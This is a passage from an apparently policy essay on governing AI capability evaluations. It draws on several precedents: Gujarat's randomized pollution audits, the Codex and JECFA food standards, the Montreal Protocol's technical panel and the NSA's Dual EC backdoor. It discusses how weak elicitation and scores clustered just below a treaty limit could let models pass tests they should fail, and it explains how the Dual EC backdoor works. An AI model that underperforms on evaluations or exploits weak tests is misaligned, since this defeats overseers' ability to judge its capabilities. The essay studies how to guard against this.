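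Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the state regulator. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. By lot, 233 of them entered a reformed system for two years while 240 stayed in the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
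- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Plants in the old system reported paying about 24,000, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the commonest kind in the sample, cost roughly 40,000.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

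Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a pollution reading below the legal limit, many of them just below it. Under the reform, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the reform, so the improvement did not come from choosing better firms. In response, plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

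The experiment can't show which part of the reform produced the results, because every plant in the reformed system got all the parts together. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. Without repeat readings, a plant could bribe even a well-paid auditor. Without random assignment, auditors known for leniency would still attract customers, and a randomly assigned auditor would still skimp on measurements if the fee didn't cover them. They also found some evidence, from outside the randomized design, that paying auditors for accuracy helped in its own right.

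The old system already had licensing and compulsory rotation, yet more than a quarter of its audits were still false in the plant's favour. American states that now designate evaluators should therefore not expect designation to do much to prevent biased evaluations while developers choose their own evaluators from the list.

### From chimneys to models

METR doesn't depend on fees from the companies it tests, so paying evaluators from a central pool would not make it more independent. Random assignment would address its real weakness, because a developer that had to accept whichever evaluator it was assigned could not respond to a harsh report by inviting a different one next time. In Gujarat, however, the law required plants to submit audits, and those that failed to do so risked closure and the loss of their water and electricity. Random assignment would achieve little if AI companies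 could refuse the evaluators assigned to them.

Another obstacle is that only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model well, and they have different specialities. In the first year of the experiment, by contrast, 42 audit firms worked in the two regions, and they all measured the same pollutants in the same way.

Spot checks would also need to be more frequent. If each job has a 20% chance of a repeat, the chance that an evaluator with n jobs faces at least one is

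$$1 - 0.8^n$$

which is 96% for an audit team with 15 plants and only 49% for an evaluator with three models. With so few models at the frontier, a second evaluator could reasonably repeat every test that decides a release.

Repeating an elicitation test differs from repeating a pollution reading because the score depends on the evaluator's effort and skill. If one evaluator reports 28% for the invented model and a second gets 46% without tuning on the scored tasks, the first probably didn't try hard enough. If the second gets a lower score, it may be less skilled. The first evaluator's pay should therefore depend on how far its score falls below the repeat score, not on how closely the two agree, and there should be a separate check against inflated scores.

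The pattern of false readings just under the limit suggests a warning sign that is easy to check. If a treaty set the limit at 40% and several developers' models scored 38% or 39%, the technical body would have grounds to look at the logs, though a handful of models could get those scores by chance.

Gujarat's auditors applied an existing standard, so the experiment is good evidence about how to organise testing but much weaker evidence about who should write the rules for it.

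### Who would run the fund

Koivula and Tlaie proposed a version of the central pool for AI in July 2025. Leading companies would contribute perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, an amount Koivula and Tlaie estimated at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, and evaluators that worked with a single company would rotate after a set period. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, but the Frontier Model Forum, the tested companies' own association, would convene the founding members and provide the first money. This would help the fund start quickly but give the Forum strong influence over its design. The scheme also has no way to make companies contribute.

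Under the law Kalkar and colleagues propose, companies would have to pay fees in advance, and a separately governed administrator would select, assign and pay the evaluators. Neither companies nor evaluators would help govern the administrator. Part of the money would go into a protected reserve for replication and retesting, which neither the funders nor the original evaluator could veto. This retesting is similar to Gujarat's repeat readings.

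Their precedent for compulsory fees is the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies, which can take legal action against companies that don't pay. They contrast it with the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's content decisions. Meta set up a $130 million trust for the Oversight Board, and members have their contracts with the trust, but the board still needs Meta to replenish the money.

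More money could make a great difference to new evaluators, though it would not transform METR, which raised more from donors in six months than Koivula and Tlaie expect any one company to contribute. Random assignment also needs more evaluators than exist today, so Kalkar and colleagues set aside part of the fund for training, shared methods and new entrants.

Under either scheme, the administrator would decide which evaluators qualify and which models they test, and so could tilt the results as effectively as a developer can now. Drawing lots among qualified evaluators would remove much of that discretion and prevent rival states from picking friendly testers. But the United States and China would each have to admit an evaluator drawn from a list that included the other's organisations, which governments would find much harder to accept than a levy.

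## Scientists and delegates kept apart: food safety standards

The Codex Alimentarius Commission has set international food standards since 1963. The UN's food and health agencies, FAO and WHO, created it, and its members are state delegations, including those of the United States, China and Russia. The scientists sit on a separate committee, the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), which has met since 1956. JECFA works out how much of a substance people can safely eat, and the delegations decide whether to turn its advice into a standard. An AI treaty that copied this design would have scientists recommend a token budget and governments decide whether to adopt it.

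A Codex standard doesn't oblige any country to change its laws. But once Codex has set a limit for a drug, exporters can more easily challenge another country's ban on meat that contains it, according to Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork*.

### How each tier works

FAO and WHO each appoint experts to a roster for five years. FAO's roster for 2023–2027 has 133 people from 34 countries, according to Food Safety Magazine's *FAO Announces JECFA Roster for 2023-2027* (2023). A panel of at least three people, one of them an independent expert, vets FAO's applicants. WHO's staff vet its applicants with help from an external referee. The two secretariats then choose members for each meeting to suit its agenda, and FAO and WHO pay for them to attend. Members serve in a personal capacity and must declare any interests connected with the substances under review.

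Choosing members meeting by meeting makes conflicts of interest easier to manage. A toxicologist who has advised one drug company can miss the meeting on that company's drug and attend the next one. For an elicitation body, this would work no better than recusal, because every meeting would affect the same few developers.

Each member country has one vote in the Commission. The rules require every effort to reach consensus before a vote. The chair judges whether delegations have made that effort, but the Commission can overrule the chair. The EU can vote on behalf of its member states. At the 2011 session it cast 27 votes, according to the official report reproduced by the University of Reading (2011).

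### Six volunteers and a safe dose

The best test of this design was ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner and heavier. It stimulates the same receptors as adrenaline, so the main worry for people who eat the meat is its effect on the heart. The United States, Canada, Japan and Mexico allow farmers to use it. The EU has banned such drugs as growth promoters since 1996.

Ungemach, in *Ractopamine (addendum)*, JECFA's 2004 assessment, recalls that the committee had earlier refused to set an acceptable daily intake because it couldn't identify a dose with no effect. It asked for more data, including data on humans. When it reviewed the drug again, the decisive evidence was a 1994 study of six healthy men, who each took a placebo and a series of rising doses, 48 hours apart. Their hearts responded clearly at 15 mg and above, and apparently not at all at 5 mg, or 67 micrograms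 per kilogram of body weight. JECFA divided that dose by 10 to allow for differences between people, and by another 5 to protect sensitive people and allow for the small sample:

$$\frac{67}{10 \times 5} = 1.34$$

It rounded the result to 1 microgram per kilogram per day, or 60 micrograms for an adult of 60 kg.

A contract research company in Texas had carried out the study. Elanco, which made the drug and was then a division of Eli Lilly, submitted the study to WHO along with dozens of other unpublished reports.

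The European Commission asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to review JECFA's work. EFSA's *Safety evaluation of ractopamine* (2009) concluded that the human study couldn't be used to set a safe daily intake. The study wasn't blinded, so expectations could have affected the results. It was also too small. It had less than a one-in-five chance of detecting a 10% rise in the volume of blood the heart pumps, and a reliable test would have needed about 60 people. The analysis also used readings taken one hour after each dose, although most effects peaked later.

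EFSA described the study as preliminary, meant to find suitable doses for a larger trial rather than to establish a no-effect dose. That description is a little harsh, because the study's title gives its aim as the "determination of a no-effect dose".

EFSA's panel also looked at each volunteer separately. Systolic blood pressure rose more after the 5 mg dose than after the placebo in four of the six men. This is weak evidence of an effect, because if the drug did nothing and each man was equally likely to show the larger rise after either one, four or more would show it after the drug in 22 of 64 possible outcomes, about a third of the time. EFSA accepted that it couldn't separate a real effect from chance, but argued that JECFA couldn't either.

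An AI test with a small token budget has the same weakness. JECFA added a safety margin to account for the small sample, but EFSA rejected this margin as more or less arbitrary. If JECFA had divided by 10 instead of 5 to cover sensitive people and the small sample, the daily limit for a 60 kg adult would have been about 40 micrograms. EFSA's cautious estimates of daily intake were 36 micrograms from treated pigs and 61 from treated cattle. On those estimates, the proposed limits for pork would have kept intake below 40 micrograms, but those for beef would not.

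EFSA had the better argument about the study, but the EU had already declined to support the proposed limits, because of its own ban, when it asked EFSA for the review. It also asked specifically whether there were scientific grounds for concern. There is no evidence that this swayed the panel. EFSA agreed with JECFA that ractopamine was unlikely to cause cancer in consumers, and said that it too would have considered the meat safe if it had accepted JECFA's limit for daily intake.

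JECFA's secretariat later told the Commission that EFSA had reviewed only the published assessment, not the raw data. That seems wrong, or at least misleading, because EFSA had obtained the original reports from the manufacturer, and its opinion includes graphs of individual volunteers' readings over eight hours. But both panels relied on data from the same six men, so the second panel added another opinion but no new evidence.

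China did provide new evidence from its own studies of how much of the drug remains in pigs, including in the lungs, which the earlier studies had not covered. FAO received three of these reports in December 2009 and a fourth in May 2010. JECFA concluded that consumers would take in about half the acceptable amount and confirmed its recommended limits. China still wanted a full assessment of lungs and other offal. Its studies show that outsiders can fill some gaps in a company's evidence when they can get the product. They could not do the same for unreleased AI models, because they cannot get them.

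### Four years of deadlock and a two-vote majority

The proposed limits reached the Commission for final adoption in July 2008, and by 2010 it still had no consensus. The chair formed a group of 11 members, with one observer from the animal-drug industry and one from a consumer organisation, to look for a compromise, but the group didn't find any. At the 2011 session the United States called for a vote on adoption. In a secret ballot on whether to hold that vote, 59 members voted in favour and 68 against, with nine abstentions (Alemanno and Capodieci, 2012, *Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance*).

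In July 2012 Ghana asked for a vote and the EU asked for it to be secret. USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) records votes of 92 to 41 for a secret ballot, 68 to 64 for proceeding, and 69 to 67 for adopting the limits. WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* (2012) reports the same final count, with seven abstentions.

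Secret voting can protect a small country from reprisals by a large trading partner. It also keeps that country's citizens, and everyone else, from learning how its delegation voted. We know some of the opponents only because they had stated their position. The Council of the EU's *Ractopamine* (2012) lists China, India and Russia among them.

The separation protected the scientists' figures throughout the dispute. The Commission adopted the same limits it had received in 2008: 10 micrograms per kilogram in muscle, 40 in liver and 90 in kidney. The delegations fought over whether to accept these limits but did not bargain over their size. An elicitation standard would benefit from the same protection, because a committee of state delegates that couldn't choose between four and five times the default token budget might well settle on four and a half, which no scientist had recommended.

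Separating scientists from delegates did much less to help governments agree. Many opponents objected to using drugs to promote growth at all, and JECFA had no mandate to settle that question. USDA said lung tissue was the only unresolved scientific issue, ignoring EFSA's criticism of the human study. In 2011 China had said that it and the EU produced 70% of the world's pork. The Codex Commission adopted the limits in 2012 over the objections of both, and EU ministers formally regretted the decision that October. An AI red line adopted over American or Chinese objections would have little value.

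Governments later repeated the argument over zilpaterol, another growth drug. In 2012 the EU opposed even asking JECFA to assess it, arguing that this would waste money because the EU would block consensus anyway. FAO's lawyer advised that drugs meeting the criteria had always gone on the list for assessment, and the Commission sent zilpaterol to JECFA. Leprêtre (2024) reports that the Commission adopted limits in two successive votes in November 2023, against firm opposition from the EU, China, Thailand and Norway.

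That was 11 years after the dispute over whether to assess the drug. Even the four years that ractopamine's standard waited for adoption would be far too long for a standard that sets a token budget for AI tests. A two-tier AI body would need a rule on which standard applies while governments argue.

### Company employees in state delegations

JECFA's members are not allowed to represent their employers, but governments can include company employees in their Codex delegations. For decades, campaigners have complained about industry's role in Codex. Multinational Monitor (1993) describes *Cracking the Codex*, a report that Tim Lang of the British group Parents for Safe Food co-wrote and 47 public-interest groups endorsed. Lang warned that a larger role for Codex in trade rules would give "global trade and corporate interests" much of the control over food safety.

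*What You Don’t Know About the Codex Can Hurt You* gives participant counts for the 2019 meetings of two committees that prepare standards for the Commission. Industry supplied more than 40% of the participants at the nutrition committee and exactly a third at the labelling committee. These figures include both company employees in state delegations and industry observers, although only delegations can vote.

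The combined figure therefore overstates industry's voting power, but industry representatives inside delegations matter more than ordinary lobbyists. *The Politics of Regulating Foods for Infants and Young Children*, a study of the nutrition committee from 2015 to 2019, notes that each delegation has one vote and that any member may be entitled to cast it as a substitute. On average, only 68 of the 189 Codex members sent a delegation each year, including about 30 high-income countries and fewer than five low-income ones.

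Industry also dominates among the observers. *Increasing the public health voice in global decision-making on nutrition labelling* counts 225 observers, of which 140 represent industry interests and 13 represent public interests. The most recent of these studies, *Understanding the Politics of Food Regulation and Public Health*, examines arguments about front-of-package nutrition labels and concludes that rich countries, non-health ministries and corporations had disproportionate influence on the guidelines.

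None of this shows that companies decided the ractopamine vote. The studies cover nutrition and labelling, where other companies have an interest, and a government that wants to export meat may support a growth drug without prompting from companies. The American delegation in 2012 included 13 government advisers and eight from outside government, but the published report doesn't list the eight or their employers.

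Even if an AI treaty barred developers' employees from the scientific tier, the American or Chinese government could still appoint them as delegates. Publishing every delegate's employer would at least expose this, and would be more disclosure than JTC 21, the European AI standards committee, provides now.

### Aspartame and the scientists' own ties

The scientific tier has had disputes about conflicts of interest too. In July 2023, the WHO's cancer agency, IARC, classified the sweetener aspartame as possibly carcinogenic. WHO's *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (2023) explains that, on the same day, JECFA reaffirmed that people could safely consume up to 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. The two findings are compatible because IARC assesses whether a substance could cause cancer at all, while JECFA assesses how much is safe.

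The campaign group U.S. Right to Know suspected that industry ties were another reason for the difference. In *Did a Coca-Cola front group sway a WHO review of aspartame?*, it said that at least six of JECFA's 13 members, including the chair and vice-chair, had ties to the International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI), an industry-backed group. It called this an obvious conflict of interest and said the public shouldn't rely on JECFA's conclusions.

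The WHO replied that, to its knowledge, none of the experts named had taken part in ILSI's activities for at least ten years, while its rules require them to disclose only the past four. Consumers' Association of Penang's *Revealed*, a reprint of The Guardian's report, includes this reply but disputes part of it, and adds that the WHO had acknowledged ILSI ties among two of the 13 other experts who helped prepare the assessment. The nutrition scholar Nestle (2023), who has long criticised ILSI, wrote that 8 of the 13 members had ties, apparently combining the two groups, in which case the correct figure would be 8 of 26.

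Nestle was more careful in her judgement than in her arithmetic, and she thought that such ties create the appearance of a conflict but don't prove bias. JECFA first set the 40-milligram limit in 1981, so bias in 2023 could at most have stopped the committee from lowering it. U.S. Right to Know had good reason to ask for fuller disclosure, but it went too far in dismissing the result.

A four-year disclosure period would cover more of the relevant history in AI than in food science. A period ending in December 2026 would start just after the launch of ChatGPT, so most people who have worked on elicitation at a leading developer would have to disclose that work. The rule would still miss an early employee who left in 2021.

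### Evidence that only the manufacturer can produce

Stricter disclosure of interests would not have improved the ractopamine study. Even with no ties to Elanco, JECFA's members would still have been assessing a study of six volunteers. An elicitation body whose scientists mainly read developers' test reports would likewise be limited by the quality of the developers' tests.

JECFA's one source of leverage was that it could refuse to set a daily intake limit until it received more data. The manufacturer wanted an international limit because it would help open export markets. An AI treaty could easily create the opposite incentive. If it forbids only models that have failed a test, a developer gains when the evidence is missing or weak. To give the developer a reason to supply the evidence, the treaty would have to forbid release until a model has passed an adequate test.

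Asking for more data also has limited value if the company decides what kind of study to provide. The company's contractor tested six volunteers, and some 15 years later EFSA calculated that the trial had needed about 60. An elicitation standard could settle such questions of study design before the developer starts testing.

The scientists also need money to check the results. In 2010 JECFA's secretariat lacked the time and resources to hold a regular meeting on the Chinese studies. Two years later the United States and the EU, which disagreed about ractopamine, jointly warned that the expert committees needed more funding and raised the possibility of taking it from non-government sources. An AI body that relied on developers for that money would lose some of the independence the two-tier design is meant to protect.

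Repeating an AI test is usually much easier than recruiting 60 people to take a heart stimulant. The scientific tier could run the larger test itself if it had its own testers, enough computing power and a legal right to use the unreleased model.

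## Industry experts as full members: the Montreal Protocol's technical panel

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out ozone-depleting chemicals, has company engineers as full members of its Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP). The panel tells governments which uses of these chemicals companies can replace, how soon and at what cost. Specialist committees do the detailed work for each industry. By April 2007, more than 900 experts from about 65 countries had served. According to a history by TEAP (2007), 47% of them were from industry, 23% from government and 9% from universities.

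The Montreal Protocol's technical panel is the strongest precedent for giving developers' employees full seats on an elicitation body. Parson's *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* (2002) credits the panel with a central part in the treaty's success, which it describes as a 95% cut in ozone-depleting chemicals within 15 years. The IPCC's *Methodological and Technological issues in Technology Transfer* cites evaluations that found the phase-out faster and cheaper than negotiators had expected. But one of the panel's committees did much worse than the others, and some of its members worked for companies that had nothing to gain from a strict answer.

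### How a company engineer gets a seat

The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/8* sets out the panel's rules, which governments adopted in 2012. Governments nominate the panel's 18 to 22 members, and the Meeting of the Parties, the assembly of the treaty's member states, appoints them for up to four years at a time. The panel includes the co-chairs of the specialist committees, who pick the rest of their committees, about 20 people each, after consulting the governments concerned. The goal is to have about half the members from developing countries and a spread of expertise in the competing alternatives.

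Members serve in a personal capacity and cannot represent a government in the treaty's negotiations while serving. This restriction may be useful, because TEAP reported in 2007 that it had more trouble enforcing its code of conduct with government employees and their paid consultants than with people from industry, though it gave no examples.

A salary from an affected company doesn't disqualify anyone from membership. Members must declare potential conflicts of interest every year, say who pays for their participation, and report changes within 30 days. An engineer working on an unannounced product can keep it confidential, but must say that something is missing from the declaration and stay out of every discussion related to the product.

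If talks and mediation fail to resolve a conflict of interest, three-quarters of the panel can vote to recuse the member. A recused member may be barred from voting only or from the discussion as well, but can still answer questions in either case, so their expertise remains available. As at the IPCC, hoping for a job doesn't count as a conflict, but a pending application does.

The declarations can be very specific. Nick Campbell, who helped write the 2007 history, disclosed that he worked for Arkema, a producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and their replacements, held stock options in the company, and was paid by it for his work on two of the committees. He also chaired the European producers' technical committee. Readers of the ozone history can take these interests into account when judging it, whereas the EU's AI panel would not admit someone with equivalent ties to an AI developer.

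The committees work by consensus and must record minority views. They report on what is feasible and may not recommend policy or judge national plans. Governments then decide, as they do at Codex.

### Why rivals kept each other honest

In 1979 two American studies used industry surveys and interviews to estimate how far the country could cut its use of CFCs, which were then common in refrigerators, foams and solvents. The Rand Corporation put the largest possible cut at 25%, whatever the price, and a committee of the National Academy of Sciences put it at 50%. In 1989 the Montreal Protocol's new technical panel reported that the world could cut the controlled CFCs by at least 95% by 2000.

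Ten more years of chemistry presumably explain some of that gap. Parson, who also wrote a book on the treaty's history, thinks timing mattered more. In 1979, companies that depended on CFCs only had a reason to say that cuts were impossible. By the time the panel started work, the treaty had already ordered a 50% cut, so they needed a way to comply. The committees let them work on the problem with their competitors' best engineers, under antitrust protection, and learn early where the market was heading.

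The committees still had to guard against members who exaggerated, so their organisers chose people with overlapping knowledge but different interests. A company selling a substitute wanted a fast phase-out, but the companies that would have to buy it stood to lose if the phase-out came too soon. Sellers of different substitutes distrusted each other's figures. Anyone who made a false claim therefore had to convince people who understood the subject and would lose money if the claim were believed. Parson reports that the panel's estimates usually proved accurate or slightly cautious, and that critics called it too timid about as often as too bold.

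Practitioners can also help carry out the changes their committee describes. Gary Taylor, a Canadian consultant, chaired the committee on halons, the gases used in fire extinguishers, from the first assessment, which UNEP (1989) summarised. He also chaired the international fire-protection organisations that had the authority to halt testing and training with halons and to approve replacements, so he could help bring about the reductions his committee described. The treaty ended halon production in industrial countries in 1994, two years before it ended CFC production. A member who ran capability testing at an AI developer could similarly adopt a better method at work as soon as the committee had agreed on it.

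But the precedent is weaker for AI developers than it appears from the 47%, because most of the industry members in the first assessment came from companies that used the chemicals. After years of obstruction by the companies that made CFCs, negotiators distrusted them and kept their employees out until 1990. The panel that found a 95% cut feasible had no CFC producers on it. TEAP says producers were invited once they supported further cuts and had turned to developing alternatives.

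The sociologist Brian Gareau is more skeptical. His *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* (2010) argues that the chemical industry accepted the treaty only when it was fairly clear that profitable substitutes were coming. Parson would probably not object much, since his explanation also relies on self-interest. Both accounts are a problem for anyone who wants to seat AI developers from the start, because developers are in a similar position to the CFC producers, who made the product that the treaty restricted.

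### Strawberries

Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers put into the soil to kill pests, weeds and fungi before they plant strawberries or tomatoes. Its makers had no substitute to sell, and they sat on the methyl bromide committee from the start. According to Parson's later book, which Gareau quotes, the panel's leaders met obstruction on this committee that they had expected, but never got, from CFC producers. In 1995 most of the committee thought a 50% cut was feasible by 2001. The rest were split between those who thought farmers could give up methyl bromide entirely and those who thought they could give up only a few per cent.

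The treaty banned the gas in industrial countries from 2005 but allowed exemptions for "critical" uses. In the United States the process starts with the growers, according to the EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*, a page from the Environmental Protection Agency:

1. Growers apply to the EPA.
2. The US government reviews the applications and nominates an amount.
3. The committee checks whether feasible alternatives exist, whether users have minimised emissions, and whether existing stocks would do.
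4. The Meeting of the Parties decides, and the EPA writes the decision into a rule.

A round can take three years. Much of the evidence on yields and costs comes from the people who want the exemption. Economists and scientists at the University of California, Davis, prepared the economic case for American strawberries with money from the California Strawberry Commission, the growers' organisation.

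The governments had also set a low bar for methyl bromide exemptions. An exemption for CFCs required that the use be necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society. An exemption for methyl bromide required only that losing the gas would cause a "significant market disruption" and that the user had no technically and economically feasible alternative. The nominating government alone judged the disruption. *Retrospective evaluation of costs associated with methyl bromide critical use exemptions* summarises a complaint by DuPuis and Gareau that the committee looked at harm to industry and ignored the costs to health and the environment. The complaint is fair about the test, but blaming the committee is partly misplaced, because governments wrote the test and never asked the committee to rule on market disruption.

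TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) lists what each country asked for and got, in tonnes:

| For use in | US nomination | Granted to US | Share granted | Granted to EU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2005 | 10,754 | 9,553 | 89% | 4,393 |
| 2007 | 7,418 | 6,749 | 91% | 689 |
| 2009 | 4,958 | 4,262 | 86% | 0 |
| 2011 | 2,388 | 2,055 | 86% | 0 |
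| 2013 | 692 | 562 | 81% | 0 |
| 2015 | 377 | 377 | 100% | 0 |
| 2016 | 235 | 235 | 100% | 0 |
| 2017 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

From 2005 to 2016, governments granted the United States 88% of the methyl bromide it nominated for exemption, close to the figure of about 90% in the EPA's *2010 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide*. The exemption for 2005, the first year of the ban, was 37% of the country's baseline, more than the 30% that the phase-out schedule had allowed in 2003 and 2004. But American users took 7,170 tonnes that year, or about 28% of the baseline.

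TEAP stated in 2007 that neither it nor its committees had ever recommended more than governments nominated or granted, except in one case involving Russian inhalers. By that account, the committee recommended a total of no more than 9,553 tonnes for the United States for 2005.

### What happened in 2004

A reversal on strawberries is not visible in the totals. Gareau (2008), who observed the treaty's meetings, recorded it in *Dangerous Holes in Global Environmental Governance*. In 2003 the United States asked for almost 2,500 tonnes of methyl bromide for strawberry fields, and the committee backed none of it. The committee saw considerable scope for growers to use mixtures containing less methyl bromide while they switched to alternatives. Projects in developing countries had found effective alternatives for every crop and situation they tested except two, neither of which involved strawberries.

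Governments held a special meeting on the exemptions in 2004. Roger Wasson, the president of the California Strawberry Commission, told the meeting that about 600 growers could not change so quickly because of steep slopes, certain soils and local regulations. When the American delegation asked the committee to respond, its co-chair, Jonathan Banks, supported the commission's request and recommended that governments grant the nominations. An EU delegate likened the proceedings to an auction and protested that European countries had nobody there to plead for more. Vanessa Bogenholm, a Californian strawberry grower who had given up the gas, argued against the exemption and got no reply from the floor. Governments granted 2,053 tonnes for strawberry fields in 2005.

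Gareau concludes that the United States used arguments about technical feasibility to protect its growers from foreign competition, especially from China. He also reports that it threatened to leave the treaty. In its closing statement at a 2003 meeting, the United States warned that a refusal "could shatter the fragile coalition" behind American participation in international bodies.

Banks had a reasonable defence. An alternative that works on a trial plot may still take several seasons to reach a whole industry, and he called the speed of that transition a very real technical barrier. California also capped the use of some replacement fumigants in each township, which an expert from another country might easily overlook. But he acknowledged that the committee "gave benefit of the doubt to the nominators" and deferred to their expertise, which a committee with enough expertise of its own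 shouldn't have needed to do. TEAP's statement that it never recommended more than governments granted doesn't show that its recommendations were low enough, since both amounts could have been far too high.

The pressure in 2004 came from the floor of a meeting and from a powerful government, so barring industry from the committee would not have prevented it. Banks also credits governments with restructuring the committee when "aggressive business interests" tried to dominate it. The committee has since limited this kind of pressure by judging every nomination against standard presumptions, for instance about doses. It can change these only if governments approve the change at a meeting the year before, so a lobbyist can no longer win a looser assumption for a single case in the middle of a round. A default token budget for AI capability tests would limit lobbying in the same way.

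Company secrets caused a separate problem. Under the treaty's criteria, governments should permit new production only if existing stocks can't meet the need. American companies held 12,994 tonnes in 2004, more than the whole American exemption for the following year. US delegates said the figures were confidential business information, so campaigners resorted to filming railway wagons full of the gas. They estimated that the stocks were at least 5,700 tonnes, which was far too low. The EPA published the totals in 2006. The United States argued that the owners could sell abroad and had no duty to supply American farmers, and TEAP accepts that private stocks may not be available for critical uses. The committee still needed to know the total, and industry members are little help when their employers want to keep such information private.

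### Whether the growers were right

The EU's exemptions fell from 4,393 tonnes to zero in four years, while American exemptions lasted 12 years. Soil, climate and regulations differ, but Spain alone received 556 tonnes for strawberry fruit in 2005 and almost none for 2007. Gareau also cites a 2005 study by Norman, which found that the final cost to American growers would be a fraction of what the nomination estimated.

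California's strawberry industry did well as its exemption shrank. The American exemption for strawberry fields fell by 80% between 2005 and 2014. Growers took in $1.2 billion in 2004, according to Gareau, and UC Santa Cruz puts sales in 2014 at $2.5 billion. Banks could answer that this shows the value of a gradual transition. That could be true even if the exemptions themselves made the industry slow to develop substitutes, as research described by UC Santa Cruz suggests.

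The exemptions also fell faster than the use of the gas. The California Department of Pesticide Regulation (2024) reports that field fumigation in the state used about 2.7 million pounds (roughly 1,200 tonnes) in 2015, down about 55% since 2007. Over the same period, the national critical-use exemption fell by 94%, to about a third of what California's fields used in 2015. The rest of the gas used there presumably came from old stocks or from a separate exemption for quarantine and shipping, which still allows some fumigation of fields. A treaty can look stricter than it is if people judge it only by what passes through its main procedure. In AI, the equivalent would be a strict test before public release and no test for models that developers use only internally.

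By 2024 the committee had a single nomination left to assess, 2.85 tonnes for a strawberry nursery in Canada.

### Who profits when a rival's model is tested hard

The ozone committees worked best when some members profited from strict findings. In AI, the obvious candidates for that role are rival developers. If the hypothetical treaty keeps one company's model off the market, that company's competitors gain customers. Their engineers also know better than anyone how to raise a model's score.

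The developers' interests diverge less than they seem to, because the standard would apply to everyone. A company whose model scores well below the 40% limit would vote for ten times the default token budget today, but its next model may exceed the limit. Even DeepSeek, which CAISI estimates is about eight months behind the American frontier, would benefit from a strict rule for less than a year. By contrast, a firm selling a harmless refrigerant could support strict limits on CFCs without worrying that they would apply to its next product. With only a few leading developers voting, each could also punish a rival at the next vote for backing a strict rule, and all of them might settle for four times the default.

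Rivals could instead test each other's models one at a time, where their interests do conflict, but no developer would willingly give a competitor its unreleased model with the safeguards off. Parson found that members stopped sharing information when a judgement was likely to bring large gains or losses to particular firms. A decision on whether a company may release its main product would be an extreme case of this.

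The question the committee is asked matters too. Engineers joined the ozone committees to find replacements for chemicals their employers already had to give up, so good answers helped them in their jobs. A developer that helps write a more demanding elicitation standard mainly increases the chance that its own product will fail the test. Its engineers might be more candid about how to run long tests cheaply and securely, or how to keep a model from leaking while outsiders test it, because their employers need those problems solved.

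Companies targeted by cyberattacks are a better match for the firms that used CFCs. Banks and hospitals lose money when a model that can break into their networks passes a weak test, and security companies have people who can judge whether a test resembles a real attack. Some of these companies rely on a developer for early access to models such as Mythos and might hesitate to vote against that developer. A committee would need several such members who depend on different developers, or on none.

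A true substitute maker would be a developer whose model is useful but lacks the forbidden capability. Suppose one company keeps the relevant virology out of its training data, while a competitor trains on everything and teaches its model to refuse. Both models would pass a light test, because neither gives instructions for making a pathogen. Testers who remove the safeguards and fine-tune both models are much more likely to find the difference, so the first company has a commercial reason to demand such rigorous testing and to explain how to do it. This could work for biological weapons, where much of the dangerous knowledge is specialised and few customers would miss it. It looks much less promising for hacking, which draws on the same programming skill that customers pay for, so a committee on hacking tests would probably look more like the one on methyl bromide.

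## When one state's agency holds the expertise: the NSA and encryption standards

The methyl bromide committee deferred to the people who wanted exemptions because those people knew their own fields best. NIST, the US standards agency that now houses CAISI, once deferred in much the same way to the National Security Agency (NSA), which employs more cryptographers than anyone else. The NSA helps to protect American information, but it also intercepts other people's communications, so it can gain from an encryption standard with a flaw that only it knows about.

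NIST writes standards for the US government's unclassified computer systems, but companies and governments around the world use them too. NIST explains that US law directs it to consult the NSA.

### Two constants and a secret number

Encryption software needs random numbers, mainly to make keys. A computer collects a little physical randomness, and a procedure called a pseudorandom generator expands this short secret into a long stream of numbers that look random. Anyone who can predict the stream can work out the keys and read the messages.

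Dual_EC_DRBG ("Dual EC") is a generator of this kind from the NSA. It uses two constants, P and Q, which are points on a mathematical curve. A computer can easily multiply such a point by a secret number, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the result. At each step the generator has a secret number, s, and derives its output from sQ and its next secret number from sP. Someone who sees the output can't find s, so they shouldn't be able to predict what comes next.

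The exception is anyone who knows the number d that connects the two constants, so that P = dQ. That person can recover sQ from the output and multiply it by d:

$$d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP$$

This gives the generator's next secret number and the numbers that follow. The generator drops 16 bits of each output, but an attacker can guess those in at most 65,536 tries. Whoever chose the constants could have picked d first and kept it. According to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, an attacker needs 32 bytes of output, and secure web connections routinely send random numbers of about that length unencrypted.

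Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, describe a test of the attack on real software. Nobody outside the NSA is known to have d, the back door's secret key, so they and their colleagues replaced the standard's constants with their own and attacked the modified software. The attack on one widely sold encryption library took less than three seconds on 16 processors. The test proved that the back door would work for anyone with the key, but not that the NSA had kept it.

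### How Dual EC became a standard

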